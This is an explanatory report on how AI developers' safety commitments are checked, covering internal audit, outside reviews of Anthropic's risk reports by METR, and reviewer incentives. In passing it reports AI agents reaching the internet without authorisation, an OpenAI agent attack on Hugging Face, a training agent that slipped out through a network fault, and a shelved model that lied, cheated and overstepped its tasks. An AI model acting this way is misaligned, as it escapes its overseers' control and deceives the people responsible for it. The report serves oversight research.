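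Anthropic has promised to log every change to its policy, both on its website and in the document itself. The signatories of the accord have made no similar promise about the December dates, but those dates are now widely reported and would be hard to change quietly. The dates in the companies' own roadmaps will be easier to change unnoticed unless somebody keeps copies of the first versions.

Neither arrangement has a formal penalty for lateness. If Anthropic misses a goal, it will have to give itself a poor grade in public. A company that misses a date under the accord risks annoying the administration and standing out from the other five, since all six share the same deadlines. That comparison is the accord's main advantage over dates that each company sets for itself. If five companies have named an auditor by New Year and one has not, journalists will be able to notice without inside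 information. Repeated missed dates could also hurt all six companies, because the accord allows that its measures may eventually become law, and the delays would strengthen the case for that.

By April 2026 the administration had missed several of its own AI deadlines, which Axios listed. The officials now overseeing the accord may do better, but their involvement doesn't guarantee that anyone will follow up on 1 January. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, is more hopeful about this kind of arrangement. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Nguyen argues that self-regulation can be effective, but that safety and public trust also require the companies to work with the government, among others. For deadlines, that would mean having at least one official keep a list of the original dates and ask about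 each one.

### How flexible the dates should be

A developer can have good reasons to revise a plan that is only a few months old. Anthropic put four versions of its policy into effect between 24 February and 26 May 2026, and some of the changes were clear improvements. Readers had noticed that one threshold, for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress, could refer either to the abilities of AI systems or to the productivity of the researchers building them. Anthropic specified the first meaning in version 3.1. In version 3.3, it revised a threshold for chemical and biological weapons to better match the danger the company had in mind. A team required to follow the old text might have met its deadline but tested for the wrong thing. Fixed dates can also encourage hurried tests, which was Anthropic's reason for lengthening the interval in 2024.

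These are mostly reasons to change definitions and methods, which can often be done without changing the date. Rapid progress can also be a reason to move a date earlier, because a developer whose models improve faster than expected may need in March a safeguard it had planned for June. A developer that adjusts its dates to the science should therefore sometimes move them earlier. If its log contains only postponements, its managers are more likely adjusting the dates to their workload.

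Managers who keep the baseline can still move a date as often as they need to, but they can't hide the total delay from a verifier who has the log. A stricter rule would have someone other than the implementer approve each postponement before the deadline passes, as some regulators do in other industries. That person would usually know less about the work and might refuse a delay that would have produced a better test. The risk is smaller if the approver can treat a short extension differently from a permanent change. In 2024, a sensible approver might have given Anthropic its three extra days and asked for a fuller explanation before agreeing to double the interval.

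## Checks inside the company: compliance staff, internal audit and the board

Most large companies already employ internal auditors, who could keep a list of original deadlines and ask about each one. Microsoft has put its safety framework under internal audit, but Anthropic and OpenAI rely mainly on compliance staff, senior executives and employees who raise concerns.

### The three lines model

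The three lines model divides up the work of managing risk. It comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, and most listed companies use it, according to *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023). The table applies the model to the invented developer that promised a security upgrade by 30 June.

| Line | Who | Job | Reports to | What they do about the upgrade |
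|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Engineers and their managers | Run the risk and control it | Chief executive | Install the new controls |
| Second | Risk and compliance staff | Advise, monitor and challenge the managers | Senior management | Ask in May whether the work is on schedule |
| Third | Internal auditors | Check the work of everyone above | Board, usually through its audit committee | Test in August whether the controls work and whether compliance staff noticed any delay |

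The separate route to the board exists because most directors work part-time and learn about the company from its executives, who may tell them what the directors want to hear. A chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit, or chief audit executive, tells it how far to trust that assessment. For example, if the risk officer reports that a model is too weak to help anyone build a weapon, the head of audit might add that the testers used a version trained to refuse such requests, so the tests may have understated what the model can do.

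More checking is not always better. Schuett warns that when teams don't coordinate, boards can tire of reading their reports, and risks can go unchecked because no team covers them.

### How an audit proceeds

The IIA's current rules, the Global Internal Audit Standards, took effect in January 2025. They would apply to the security upgrade roughly as follows.

The auditors start by setting the scope, which should be a question narrow enough to answer. Here, they might ask whether only approved staff have been able to copy the model's weights since 30 June.

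The auditors then gather evidence. The security manager's word that the upgrade is finished is some evidence, but they would get stronger evidence by pulling the access records themselves and trying to copy a file from an ordinary account. Suppose they try 50 accounts that should no longer have access, and 12 still get in through an old tool.

An audit finding compares what the auditors saw with what the company promised, and explains how the gap arose and why it matters. In this case, the gap arose because nobody had switched off the old tool, and it mattered because anyone who stole one of the 12 passwords could take the model.

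Next, the auditors and managers decide what to do. The final report must name who will deal with each finding and give their planned completion date. For example, the head of infrastructure might agree to remove the tool by 30 September.

In October the auditors follow up by trying the accounts again. If the tool still works, the Standards require them to obtain an explanation from the managers and record it. The chief audit executive must then judge whether, by delaying, the managers have accepted more risk than the company is willing to bear. If so, the executive raises the matter with senior management and, if that fails, with the board.

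Under this procedure, managers can't extend a deadline just by letting it pass. But the auditors have no power to remove the tool, block a release or dismiss anyone, so the result still depends on whether managers or directors act.

### Evidence from other industries

Schuett cites studies that link internal audit to stronger controls, less fraud and better financial performance. In one, from 2011, Lin and colleagues looked at about two hundred American companies that had to disclose serious weaknesses in their financial controls. Companies disclosed fewer weaknesses when their internal auditors were better educated or checked whether managers had fixed earlier problems. They disclosed more when the internal auditors coordinated with the external ones, perhaps because the two groups found more together.

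The study gives some support for follow-up, but a company may disclose few weaknesses either because its controls are good or because it fails to detect problems. Well-run companies may also have both better auditors and better controls, without one causing the other. Another study Schuett cites, by Carcello and colleagues, links audits to a fall in perceived risk, which may differ from actual risk. None of this research covers AI developers.

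The collapse of Barings, a London bank, shows what can happen when managers do not act on an audit finding. In 1994 the bank's internal auditors visited its Singapore office, where Nick Leeson ran both the trading desk and the back office that recorded and settled the trades. They warned that he had too much power and recommended that someone else run the back office. Managers had not made the change by February 1995, when the bank collapsed because Leeson had lost more than £800 million, most of it after the audit.

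The auditors identified the arrangement that let Leeson hide his losses, but they missed the secret account where he was hiding them. If they had found the account, managers would probably have acted at once. A warning that one person holds too many roles is easier to put off, because nothing has visibly gone wrong yet. Many findings about AI safety plans would be warnings of this kind.

### The case for internal audit at AI developers

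Developers' own staff run many of the tests for dangerous abilities, and Schuett warns that self-interest may lead them to play down a worrying result without realising it. He suggests that internal auditors sit in on discussions of test results and challenge interpretations that suit the company. They would also interview staff and read documents to check whether the company was following its framework in substance or only as a formality. They could ask how it had chosen which abilities to test for, and hire outsiders to test its security by trying to break in.

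Internal audit would give directors information that did not come from the executives. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly because some directors felt he had withheld important information from them. He soon returned, and directors who had voted to dismiss him resigned. Schuett does not claim that internal audit would have changed the outcome, but the episode shows how much can depend on what a board knows.

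Auditors could also receive complaints from staff, although this is not one of their usual jobs. For example, an internal auditor could have told the board about the two OpenAI employees' warning of poor monitoring.

Schuett sees three main drawbacks to internal audit. First, auditors cause friction and delay. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and he thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws that took further weeks or months to fix. Second, senior managers can gain informal influence over auditors who are independent on paper. Third, few people know both AI and auditing. An auditor who doesn't understand a test of a model's weapons-related capabilities can confirm that it took place on time but can't judge its quality.

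He sees these as reasons to add outside auditors and, eventually, regulation. When he wrote, no leading developer appeared to have an internal audit team, and he did not say how one would work from day to day.

### A design for an AI audit team

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares audits of the model, the systems around it, and the way the company makes decisions.

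Audits of the model give the most direct evidence of danger, but they need scarce specialists, delay releases and go out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways past the safeguards. Audits of the surrounding systems cover areas such as access to the weights, monitoring and incident response. They need fewer AI specialists, and their results last longer. Audits of decision-making are the cheapest, and their results last longest. An auditor could check, for example, who approved a release, which test results they had seen and whether anyone had the authority to refuse.

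For a team that wants to catch missed commitments, the cheaper audits seem like the better place to start. Many commitments in a safety framework specify who must do something and when, and an auditor can check these without being able to judge a biology experiment. But the team would then be reviewing only compliance.

Gomez and colleagues see advantages in an audit team that mixes employees and outside specialists. A chief audit executive inside the company would report to the board and bring in the specialists. The company could then keep its most sensitive material among employees and give the specialists only what they need.

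The hardest choice is how much to let auditors see. Gomez and colleagues sort what auditors might see into four kinds: policies and organisation charts; internal reports and system designs; interviews and incident records; and technical material such as logs, code and test results. Technical material allows a better audit but does the most damage if it leaks. But auditors who see only policies and internal reports mostly read managers' accounts of their own work.

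Gomez and colleagues compare yearly, half-yearly, quarterly and continuous audits. By their figure, major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a company could release three between annual audits. They would set different intervals for different subjects. Auditors could, for example, check access records quarterly and review the board's role yearly.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have in 2026

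Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer resembles a head of compliance but has a larger say in decisions. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in-house experts draft each risk report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The officer and the chief executive then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for the company's plans. They normally send the report to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only after approving it. The board and trust must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the dangers its rivals already pose.

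The directors receive the colleagues' criticisms along with the report, so they can see where the experts disagreed. Anthropic promises to show the full report to at least 200 employees, any of whom might notice a claim that does not match their own work. Staff can also report possible breaches of the policy anonymously. The company says it will investigate every complaint, record what it finds and update the board each quarter, even on complaints it could not substantiate, so a director can ask why managers rejected one.

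These channels work only if an employee notices a problem and decides to report it. An auditor looks for problems, including those a team has come to regard as normal. Anthropic promises a regular internal review of how it carries out the policy, but the policy sets no interval and does not require the reviewers to be independent of the officer.

OpenAI spreads the work among more people. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal leaders, recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal duties. Legal and compliance staff check that the people managing risk follow this second framework, and the company assesses the framework at least once a year. OpenAI also promises to write and carry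 out a corrective plan if it finds that it has departed from the European Union's code of practice for AI models.

The governance framework does not mention internal audit. Lawyers and compliance officers are well qualified to spot a missed legal deadline but less qualified to judge a test of biological knowledge. A company's lawyers must also protect it from liability, which could make them reluctant to put a damaging finding in writing.

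OpenAI has added further reviews since its agents attacked Hugging Face. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, argues that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. Ideally this would be a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, about how risky an activity is. A reviewer can challenge a specific step in such an argument more easily than an executive's general assurance. But OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and has published only initial guidelines, so an auditor would not yet have a settled standard to apply.

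On 18 November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers models from research through use by staff to public release. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage, according to a Japanese news summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The Safety Advisory Group may examine these decisions, and the board committee oversees them. The review before staff use is a useful addition because the model then gains access to the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages.

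Detection has become faster too. On 20 September an agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot through a fault in the system that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. Staff stopped the job after two and a half hours, and OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October. In the earlier incident, the security response began on 5 July, about 40 days after the agents first used the internet without authorisation.

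No auditor could watch every run as a monitor does, but somebody still needs to check how staff respond to the monitor's alerts, since the staff on call in June let the evaluation continue. OpenAI can now cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, and it says jobs stop automatically if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet. An auditor could test both claims by staging a breach without warning the staff on duty.

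### The release that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that internal testing revealed the problems.

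In this case an internal check worked. OpenAI's staff found a problem before the public could use the model, and the company gave up a planned release because of it. OpenAI presumably lost some sales, since the model was supposed to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. The decision may have been easier because the company had already launched three other models that month and was under close scrutiny after the Hugging Face attack.

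The case is weaker evidence for internal audit, because the head of safety systems belongs to management. Managers enforced a standard on themselves, as they are supposed to, and no one independent had to overrule them. Outsiders also can't tell whether the model broke a written rule or executives used their discretion. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", and the company confirmed the decision only after The Wall Street Journal reported it.

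### Two checks that use the same evidence

Anthropic and OpenAI each have several internal checks, but the number of checks is a poor guide to how much they catch. Suppose a developer has 100 lapses in a year, and that compliance staff and internal auditors would each catch 60 of them. If the auditors gather their own evidence and their mistakes are unrelated to those of the compliance staff, they will catch 60% of the 40 lapses that compliance staff missed, which is 24. Only 16 get past both:

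0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16

Now suppose the auditors work only from the file that compliance staff put together. Neither team can see a lapse that is missing from the file, so about 40 lapses get through. The auditors might catch a few by reading the same evidence more carefully, but otherwise the company gains almost nothing from the second check.

Most real arrangements fall somewhere in between. If *s* is the share of lapses for which the auditors depend entirely on the compliance file, the proportion that both teams miss is:

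0.4 × [*s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.4] = 0.16 + 0.24*s*

Two checks that share half their evidence miss 28% of problems. With a third check of the same quality, the miss rate would be 6.4% if all three were independent, but 40% if they all read the same file. The White House accord provides for an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee, so its miss rate could be near either figure.

Even a 16% miss rate is probably optimistic, because some lapses are hard for anyone to find. Suppose half of them are easy, such as a missing report, and each team catches 90% of those. The other half are hard, such as a test that looks sound but isn't, and each team catches only 30%. Each team still catches 60% overall. If the teams work from separate evidence, 1% of the easy lapses and 49% of the hard ones get past both, or 25% of the total. The auditors would need different skills or methods, as well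 as their own evidence, to do better on the hard ones.

In all these examples the auditors have the same title and the same independence from management. That independence makes it easier for them to report what they find, but it doesn't help them discover a lapse that managers have left out of the file. To find such lapses, they need their own access to logs, test results and staff.

Gathering all the evidence twice would be expensive, and under the IIA's standards, audit chiefs should consider relying on other checkers' work. As a compromise, a developer's auditors could pick a few commitments at random each quarter, check the original records and compare their findings with what compliance staff reported. If their findings often differed from the reports, the board would know to trust the rest of the compliance reports less, and the auditors would know where to look next.

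## Outside reviewers hired by the developer

An internal auditor's findings normally go only to the board. A developer needs an outsider's confirmation to convince customers, rivals or the public that it has kept its promises, but the outsider sees only what the developer agrees to show. So far, developers have mostly asked outsiders to test models or comment on risk reports. Few have promised to let anyone check whether they carried out their plans.

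### How a compliance review would work

Homewood and colleagues compared six kinds of reviewer that a developer could commission for a compliance review and found none that was strong in every respect. The Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) know how to run such a review and keep a client's secrets, but know little about advanced AI. Evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research know AI well, but as of 2025 they had never done a compliance review. A developer could hire an accounting firm and have it bring in AI specialists, but this costs more and can make it unclear who is responsible for the result.

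The developer must also decide what evidence to give the reviewer. As with internal auditors, this can range from organisation charts to system logs and live tests. If the invented developer that promised a security upgrade by 30 June provided only paperwork, the reviewer might have to accept a manager's signed statement that the upgrade was finished. A reviewer who could test the live system might find the 12 old accounts that still worked.

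The reviewer can judge compliance by grading the framework's promises as written. This takes little work, but many of the promises are vague. Alternatively, the company can translate each promise into controls, specific measures that a reviewer can mark as present or absent. For a promise to keep a safety case accurate after release, Homewood and colleagues suggest controls such as naming two staff members to monitor it and holding a meeting after every release. The reviewer then tests a random selection of controls. Controls are good at catching skipped work but worse at catching superficial work, since a company could hold every meeting and still have an inaccurate safety case.

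Homewood and colleagues combine these choices into three versions of a review:

| Choice | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four firm | Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | Big Four firm and several specialists |
| Evidence | Charts, minutes and signed statements | Also internal reports and staff interviews | Also observation of work, logs and live tests |
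| Standard | The framework's own wording | A short list of controls | A full list of controls |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary of the findings |
| What a failure delays | Nothing | Certain actions, such as a release, until a few key areas comply | Certain actions, until a wider set of key areas complies |
| Timing | Whenever the company chooses | Yearly | Yearly |

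The minimalist version would catch very few departures from the risk plan. A developer could pick a convenient month, show the reviewer only paperwork and announce that a review had taken place. Homewood and colleagues see both this version and the more ambitious one as realistic first steps. Even in the stronger versions, the developer could choose which findings it agrees with before delaying anything.

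Homewood and colleagues suggest that outside review could benefit the whole industry as well as a company's own board. Some developers, including Meta and OpenAI, define acceptable risk partly by what their rivals have released. A credible report that one company is keeping its promises could make the others feel less pressure to release untested models.

Better planning could reduce some of the drawbacks. Staff may not speak openly to reviewers because they fear retaliation, or because a written record that the company knew of a danger and did nothing could help someone sue it. Private interviews and protection for whistleblowers would help. Some promises are too vague for anyone to tell whether the company kept them, so Homewood and colleagues suggest that reviewers list these for the company to clarify.

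### Four levels of assurance

A clean report from a reviewer who read three policies can look much like one from a reviewer who spent months inside the company. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026 to make the difference visible.

At AAL-1, which corresponds to the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can vouch mainly for a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a baseline for every developer whose systems are within a year of the most capable. At AAL-2, auditors see more confidential material, rely less on the company's claims and examine how the company as a whole manages risk. This is the near-term goal for the developers closest to the frontier.

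At AAL-3 and AAL-4, auditors would take even less on trust. At AAL-4, they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Brundage and colleagues say neither level is feasible yet and call for research and trials to make them so.

At the two levels now available, a company determined to deceive its auditors might succeed. This may matter less for slippage than it seems, because most of the known cases involved delays, disputed wording or weak tests rather than deception. AAL-2 should be enough to expose the unfinished security upgrade if the auditors can try the old accounts themselves.

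Brundage and colleagues also want every audit finding to include the assumptions behind it and to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. For example, a finding about a model's safeguards might expire when the company retrains the model.

### What developers have promised

Developers' promises are much weaker than either proposal. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most developers could improve a great deal without devising new practices.

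The scores measure what companies promised on paper, so a careful company with a short document would do badly. But a reviewer checking compliance has only that document to work from. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the industry group, similarly says its members carry out outside assessments "where appropriate". A reviewer could rarely show that a company had broken such a promise.

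By May 2025 OpenAI had promised outside audits of its security controls, which are only part of its framework. Anthropic and G42 go further by promising yearly outside reviews.

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it retained its promise of outside review, which covers only whether it follows its procedures. At least one review should have taken place by the middle of that year, but Anthropic does not appear to have published one. The outside reviews it has published are about the quality of its risk assessments, so they don't settle whether it followed its procedures. An unpublished review could still be useful to Anthropic's board, but the public would have no way of knowing whether it had even taken place.

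### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's work for Anthropic is the most detailed public example of substantive review. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts free use of developers' models but no payment, so Anthropic is not a paying client.

The first review covered *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025), which assessed the risk that the company's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models would carry out sabotage. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues called the report practice for duties that the company's policy might later impose, and concluded that the risk of the models contributing to a catastrophe was very low. Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without redactions so that METR could judge what the public version left out. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025),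 METR agreed with the conclusion.

In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic supplied the unredacted text and a draft of its own internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) again agreed that the risk was very low, but found several of the supporting claims weak. It added that it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence, but a developer can't have it before a release.

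### The conclusion that lacked support

METR was more critical in May 2026, when it reviewed another section of Anthropic's February risk report, on whether Opus 4.6 could automate research, especially AI research. Such automation could greatly speed up the development of more dangerous models. Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe was very low, but METR wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

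Anthropic's models had become too capable for most of its usual tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 40% would have had to give the same answer as one who put it at 1%, although only the 1% estimate is consistent with a claim that the risk is very low.

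Five of the 16 participants at first gave answers that implied more risk. Anthropic asked those five what they had meant, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic said the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more doubtful about the model on reflection. In METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the reviewers said they had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but they had seen only summaries of the conversations. They also thought the survey's title and introduction might have nudged staff towards reassuring answers.

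METR also objected more broadly that showing a model can't fully replace researchers is not enough to show that the danger is low. Progress could speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering and ran all the experiments, even if people still chose the direction of research.

METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but it relied on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests and the model's record in public use. It classed the faults as significant rather than critical, meaning they did not overturn the conclusion. METR said that without the outside evidence, it would probably have asked Anthropic for much more information.

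A compliance review could easily have missed this, because Anthropic had assessed the risk and published its reasoning. The survey was a main input to Anthropic's decision that Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. If the survey's result had been wrong, the company could have avoided new duties while meeting every deadline.

METR sent Anthropic two versions of its review on 27 April. One covered the report as it stood, and the other assumed that Anthropic would make certain corrections, such as explaining the missing answer. The second version dropped one significant fault and one minor one, but kept the main criticisms of the survey. METR recommended a larger sample, more neutral questions and an answer option for very low probabilities, but set no dates for these changes. Professional standards would have required an internal auditor to record who would deal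 with each finding and by when.

### More access, more redactions

Anthropic could have stopped METR from publishing the May review, but it did not do so, and it removed nothing. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow redactions but no general veto.

The terms of these reviews varied that autumn. For a review of Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, METR (2026) had ten working days of access to the model and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, which could edit the published summary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of its August report. Anthropic still had a veto over that review but again removed nothing.

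The newest arrangement gives METR more freedom. Six of its staff have nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and the company cannot veto their risk analysis, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026).

On 5 November, METR published the results of its deepest look inside Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work lasted eleven weeks, took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and included about fifteen interviews. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then.

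The review also exposed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August. In the public version, the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company gave a central estimate just below 2 in the private version and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. The public sentence was defensible, because Anthropic also thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. Still, only someone who had read both versions could have known that the public one sounded more certain.

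The public also has to take much of METR's own reasoning on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. Anthropic said it removed information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing, so readers know how much of the evidence they cannot check.

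### Who can ask for a review

Anthropic agreed to all of these reviews voluntarily. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request an outside review of a risk report. The Trust had not done so for the August report when Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, urged it to use this power next time. It may have seen little need so far because Anthropic was already inviting METR to conduct reviews. The power would matter more if the company lost interest in outside review or disliked a reviewer's findings.

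Outside reviewers can also investigate after something has gone wrong, as METR is doing at OpenAI's request following the Hugging Face attack. They can start with the incident's logs and work backwards, which is easier than searching for a failure nobody has noticed. But they still rely on people inside the company. Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss Tomek Korbak, METR's technical contact at the company, his successor may be more cautious about what to tell METR.

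### What companies do with the findings

Outside findings reduce risk only if someone acts on them. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, November 2026), Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for evidence that companies act on them. They collected 449 evaluations published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings. In 211 of these, tests revealed a possible safety hazard, as defined by developers' own frameworks, in an identifiable model or company.

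The researchers then looked for responses to 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk. A response counted only if it was a specific measure proportionate to the risk, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model. The company also had to describe it publicly and credit the finding. For 154 of these findings, or 86%, they found no such response.

Companies may have ignored fewer than 86% of the warnings, because a developer that fixed a problem quietly, or without crediting the evaluator, would count as not having responded. But even if developers had quietly fixed half of the 154, they would have left 77 of the 179 findings, or 43%, without a proper response. Many of the evaluators were also uninvited, and a company may pay more attention to a reviewer it has asked for help.

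The Belfer Center researchers found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 hazards in some way but took binding action in only one case. The researchers recommend formal procedures for companies to respond to findings and for someone to check the repairs, as in industries such as food, medicines and transport.

### Secrecy, speed and scarce expertise

Developers worry that reviewers will leak secrets. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents involving outside parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020, although that count includes outsiders of every kind. Developers can record which files a reviewer opens and keep the most sensitive ones in a supervised room. METR restricts information about unreleased models to the researchers working on them, who use codenames (METR, 2026).

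The reviewer can also write different reports for different readers. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes giving the company and an oversight body the full findings, and everyone else a structured statement of the result, scope and limitations. This addresses concerns about leaks better than it addresses the public's concerns about trust, but the oversight body could at least check from outside the company whether the redactions were justified. Anthropic's arrangement with METR includes no such body, so METR can report that evidence is missing but cannot appeal to anyone to restore it.

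Keeping up with new models is a harder problem. By the time METR finished reviewing the February risk report, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered. In November, METR's doubts about the early warning threshold concerned models from 113 days earlier. Gomez and colleagues put the usual gap between major models at about 110 days, so a reviewer working at that pace would stay about one model behind.

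Embedded evaluators could shorten the delay because they would not have to request each document. They are still rare, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that most outside evaluations have not included access to a developer's live internal systems. Reviewers could also complete some checks sooner than others. Judging whether AI is accelerating research may take months, but someone with the right access could probably check within days whether a security upgrade was finished on 30 June.

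A shortage of experts limits how much outside review is possible. METR's eleven-week assessment took about 28 person-weeks for one subject at one company. If reviewers did the same work every quarter for the twelve developers that had published frameworks by December 2025, they would need about 1,320 person-weeks a year, or 29 people working 46 weeks each. That is a small workforce compared with accounting's, but it would cover only one kind of risk, and developers want to hire the same people.

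No single organisation has all the necessary skills. METR, for example, says it lacks expertise in weapons and cybersecurity. Anthropic also works with Accenture and with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that the methods themselves are immature, which limits how much adding reviewers can help.

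Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of verifying and auditing is premature. Companies rarely make standardised safety claims that an outsider could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. This is a serious objection to relying on substantive reviews, since two competent reviewers might disagree and neither could prove the other wrong. It has less force against compliance reviews of specific, dated promises. Reviewers can also help make claims easier to check. METR could not tell from Anthropic's survey whether employees put the chance at 1% or 40%, but it could have if the survey had used the answer options METR recommended.

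## How the verifier's appointment and pay affect what is reported

A reviewer who discovers a missed commitment still has to report it, and may lose future work by doing so if the developer chose the reviewer, pays the fee and can hire someone else next year. Researchers have measured how this incentive affects reporting in pollution audits, factory inspections, car tests and bond ratings, and some of their findings carry over to AI.

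### A reviewer's incentives in numbers

Suppose an outside firm reviews the invented developer that promised a security upgrade by 30 June, and finds the upgrade unfinished. A firm that cared only about money would report this honestly when:

chance of a re-check × penalty for a false report > expected fees lost by angering the client

The firm charges $200,000 a year and hopes for three more years of work, worth $600,000. It thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer would drop it after a bad report, so honesty would cost it an expected $300,000 in future fees. The developer would also withhold $50,000 of this year's fee, bringing the expected loss to $350,000. If the firm lies, there is a 5% chance that someone re-checks the upgrade and exposes the false report, which would cost the firm $2 million in fines and lost business. The expected penalty for lying is therefore $100,000, which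 is $250,000 less than the expected loss from an honest report.

The table shows how three reforms would change the result.

| Arrangement | Expected penalty for lying | Expected fees lost by honesty | What pays better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses and pays, 5% re-checks | $100,000 | $350,000 | Lying, by $250,000 |
| Random assignment of reviewers | $100,000 | $50,000 | Honesty, by $50,000 |
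| Fees from a common pool | $100,000 | $300,000 | Lying, by $200,000 |
| 20% re-checks | $400,000 | $350,000 | Honesty, by $50,000 |
| All three reforms | $400,000 | $0 | Honesty, by $400,000 |

Random assignment protects a verifier's future fees because the developer can no longer replace the verifier. Paying the verifier from a pool protects this year's fee but does little on its own, because a developer that still chooses its verifier can hire a different one next year. Re-checking reports makes lies more likely to be discovered.

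The size of the margin matters because the developer could offer a secret payment. With random assignment alone, any bribe above $50,000 would make lying worthwhile. With all three reforms, the bribe would have to exceed $400,000.

Real reviewers are less calculating than this. Many would report the problem even if it lost them money, and others would persuade themselves that a good client's lapse was minor without thinking about the fee. The model also assumes that a re-check can prove a report false, which is realistic for a security upgrade but often not for a judgement about how dangerous an AI system is.

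### The Gujarat experiment

The best test of these reforms took place in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chooses and pays its own auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state regulator.

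Under the system's rules, auditors needed technical qualifications and new certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and could lose their certification for a false report. The regulator still distrusted the reports and barely used them. Plants paid about $480 for an audit, but a proper one cost about $800 at a textile plant, the most common kind, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

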